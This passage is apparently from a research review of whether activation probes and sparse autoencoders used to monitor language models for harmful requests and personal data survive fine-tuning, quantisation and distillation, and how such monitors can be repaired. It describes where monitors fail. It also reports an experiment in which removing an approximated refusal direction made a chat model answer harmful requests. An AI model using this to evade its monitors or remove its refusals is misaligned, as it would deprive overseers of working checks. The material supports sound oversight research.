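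The evidence that real probes beat the cosine is weaker than it appears from the four percentages. The nominal 95% interval around each share extends at least 11 percentage points on either side, and the true uncertainty is larger because the eight test groups shared most of their training data. A test that treats the four families as four observations gives p = 0.035 for the distilled models. For the chat models, the share was above the cosine in two families and below it in the other two. Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory.

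### Harmful prompts and alarming words

A copied probe is limited by what the original can detect. On XSTest, whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, the best text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes on the base models. On OR-Bench, the text classifier scored 0.640, while the probes ranged from 0.669 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.840 for Qwen2.5-32B.

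At their default threshold, the probes on the base models flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, so they partly detect how harmful a prompt sounds.

Transfer made these false alarms more frequent. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. The probes' AUROCs on OR-Bench changed little, so the scores probably shifted upwards as a whole, and a new threshold would correct most of the increase. Thresholds carried over even less well between datasets. On the base models, a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of toxic OR-Bench prompts.

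### Twelve kinds of update

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested a wider range of probes on smaller updates to two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The four probes detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and unsafe XSTest prompts, respectively. Duan calls the last one a refusal-compliance monitor, but its labels describe the prompts, not whether the model refuses.

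Five of the twelve updates were forms of *quantisation*, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The other seven used *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computation because it leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and learns only an addition to it. This addition is the product of two thin matrices, so its rank is low, in this case 16. Duan trained one adapter on general instructions, one on safety and one on removing personal data from text, and tested each both as a separate addition and merged into W. The two versions should differ only by rounding. The last update was a safety adapter trained on a model quantised to four bits, a method called QLoRA.

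Duan trained each probe on five different subsamples of the data at each of six layers. A *cell* is one combination of model, probe, update, layer and subsample. Three of the quantisation methods were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 cells.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Fall of at least 0.05 | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, five methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
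| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Quantisation probably does little harm to a probe because its rounding errors have no particular relation to the probe's weight vector. In 3,584 dimensions, an error in a random direction has a component along that vector only about a sixtieth as long as the error itself. Fine-tuning shifts activations systematically, and nothing in its objective keeps them close to those the old probe was trained on.

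The fine-tuning percentages are less certain than the number of cells would lead a reader to expect, because the main results come from only four adapters per model, and the merged versions repeat three of them. Separately trained safety adapters gave similar results, but Duan did not vary the rank or the amount of training. The comparison between LoRA and QLoRA is also uneven, because the LoRA figure averages three adapters while the QLoRA figure comes only from safety training.

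Results for individual probes varied much more. The published rates combine quantisation with fine-tuning, but only 16 of the 768 large falls came from quantisation, so we can estimate the rates for fine-tuning alone.

| Probe | Median AUROC before update | Fall of at least 0.05, all updates | Fall of at least 0.05, fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | 57% | 82–86% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 36% | 50–54% |
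| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21% | 31% |
| XSTest | 0.993 | 8% | 8–12% |

The better a probe was before the update, the less often its AUROC fell by 0.05. This is partly because the same fall in AUROC requires a larger proportional loss of separation (d′) when the starting AUROC is higher. A fall from 0.993 to 0.943 requires a 35% loss, while a fall from 0.848 to 0.798 requires 19%. If we apply the median changes to the median starting values, separation falls by roughly 31% for personal data, 12% for both harmful requests and high stakes, and 8% for XSTest. The AUROC scale may therefore explain the difference between the harmful-requests and high-stakes probes, but the personal-data probe seems more fragile.

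Duan suggests that personal data may occupy low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily displaces, and that the adapter trained to remove such data may have changed the representation the probe uses. The second explanation can't account for most of the damage, because even if every cell with that adapter had a large fall, at least 224 of the 300 cells with other adapters must have had one too.

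Probes that use activations from the model's answer may be more fragile than probes that use the prompt. In a check on 12 cells, AUROC fell by 0.082 for the answer probes and by 0.030 for the prompt probes.

### Is XSTest unusually easy to transfer?

Tsatsos and Duan both found that probes trained on XSTest usually survive fine-tuning, although they seem to disagree about its effects. Duan's probe for harmful requests had nearly the same purpose as the XSTest probes, but it was trained on WildGuardMix and lost at least 0.05 in about half of the fine-tuning cells. Tsatsos might have found larger losses with those training prompts. The OR-Bench results don't settle this, because Tsatsos used OR-Bench only for testing and trained every probe on XSTest.

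Other differences between the studies explain the contrast less well. Tsatsos found smaller losses even though distillation on 800,000 examples should change a model more than a rank-16 adapter does. Tsatsos also tested mean-difference probes at every layer, and the largest loss was 0.030, so the choice of layer is not responsible either. Duan used the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, where the model is about to begin its answer. Training that changes answers may alter the activation there more than it alters an average over the last eight tokens of plain text, but Duan's XSTest probe used the same token and remained stable.

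It isn't clear why XSTest gives different results. It has only 450 prompts, and Duan's test set was a 30% sample, so the estimate for XSTest is the noisiest of the four. Tsatsos also used a harder test, holding out whole types of prompt, which probably explains why the AUROCs there start at about 0.9 rather than 0.99. The most direct test of the difference would be to train probes on both XSTest and WildGuardMix and copy them to the same successors. Until someone does this, good transfer on XSTest is weak evidence that probes trained on other data will transfer, and weaker evidence that probes for other properties will.

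### Repair without labels

A successor can still hold the information a probe needs even when the copied probe fails. Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Training new probes requires labels, so Duan also tested a repair that uses only unlabelled prompts. As with unrelated models, it fits a map from the updated activations back to the old ones, and then applies the unchanged probe. Duan tried this on a selection of 216 cells, and it repaired all 111 that needed it. None of them needed the more demanding fallbacks, which were recalibrating the scores, fitting a new classifier to a few labels, and full retraining.

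Duan used two controls. The first replaces the fitted map with a random rotation to test whether the repair depends on the particular map. It is easy to beat because a random rotation leaves the probe nearly perpendicular to the correct direction. The second is more informative because it fits the map to shuffled pairs of activations, which tests whether matching the two models' overall statistics would be enough.

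Duan fitted one map for each model, update and layer, but doesn't state whether the maps were orthogonal, and there seems to be no public code to check. General linear maps could also have undone stretching, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning merely rotates the activations. Measuring how much of the damage comes from rotation would require a comparison with orthogonal maps. Duan's maps were apparently not specific to one probe, so a single map should be able to repair several probes at once.

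The repair requires the old model or stored activations from it. It is most useful when the original labels are missing. All four of Duan's probes detect properties of the prompt, so if the old labels are available, the probes can be retrained on the updated model instead. The repair can't help if the update has removed the property a probe detects from the activations.

Duan trained a model to predict how much a probe's AUROC would fall after an update, using information available beforehand, such as the type of update, the layer and the geometry of the activations. For a type of update it had not seen, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the true falls, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. For an unseen language model, the improvement was only from 0.64 to 0.67. Developers with many probes could use these predictions to decide which to check first, but the predictions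 are not accurate enough to replace the checks.

### Sparse autoencoders on successors

Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to reuse them across models too. Tsatsos cites a 2024 test on Mistral-7B, in which replacing the chat model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction kept 98.85% of the model's performance at predicting text when the SAE was trained on the base model, and 99.01% when it was trained on the chat model. In the same test on Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during fine-tuning, the base model's SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

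This performance measure can hide a loss of detail. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that SAEs trained on the base model raised the prediction loss of Gemma 2 9B's chat version only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat version did. The paper suggests that fine-tuning mostly reweights existing features and adds some chat-specific ones that hardly affect next-token prediction. An SAE that missed the new features would then reconstruct activations less accurately without making predictions much worse, but a safety probe might need those features.

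*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to reconstruct the refusal direction in a Gemma chat model. The reconstruction from a base-model SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the true direction. Further training the SAE on chat data raised this to 0.98, although the two versions had similar effects on prediction loss.

Even when reconstruction works, a feature may no longer fire on the same inputs. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. The unexplained share of the variance rose by about 5 percentage points when the text changed from web pages to chats, and by another 2 or 3 when the model changed as well. On the roughly 13% to 17% of tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, only 10% to 50%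 of the features active in either model were active in both.

Some turnover is inevitable because these SAEs keep only the 100 strongest features, and a small change can push one below the cutoff. The refusal experiment is therefore more convincing. Galichin and colleagues took the 64 SAE features of Gemma-2-2B that responded most strongly to harmful requests in the chat model and combined them to approximate its refusal direction. The approximation had a cosine of only 0.51 with the true direction, but removing it made the chat model answer harmful requests about as often as removing the true direction did. Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests about half the time. Features chosen in the same way from the base model had much weaker effects, and only five of the 64 matched those from the chat model. The base model saw prompts without the chat template, so the comparison isn't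 perfectly clean, but it suggests that a monitor built on individual SAE features can fail even though the dictionary as a whole still fits.

Differences can also accumulate over several generations. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) followed two families of models through five generations, each trained on text generated by its predecessors. SAEs from before this training reconstructed each later generation less well. Further training of the SAEs removed most of the reconstruction error. In Pythia, however, probes that used only a few of the SAE's features still performed worse than before, although probes that used all of them did not. Better reconstruction evidently doesn't guarantee that each feature can still be used as before, though the size of the effect is uncertain because the study trained only one lineage per family.
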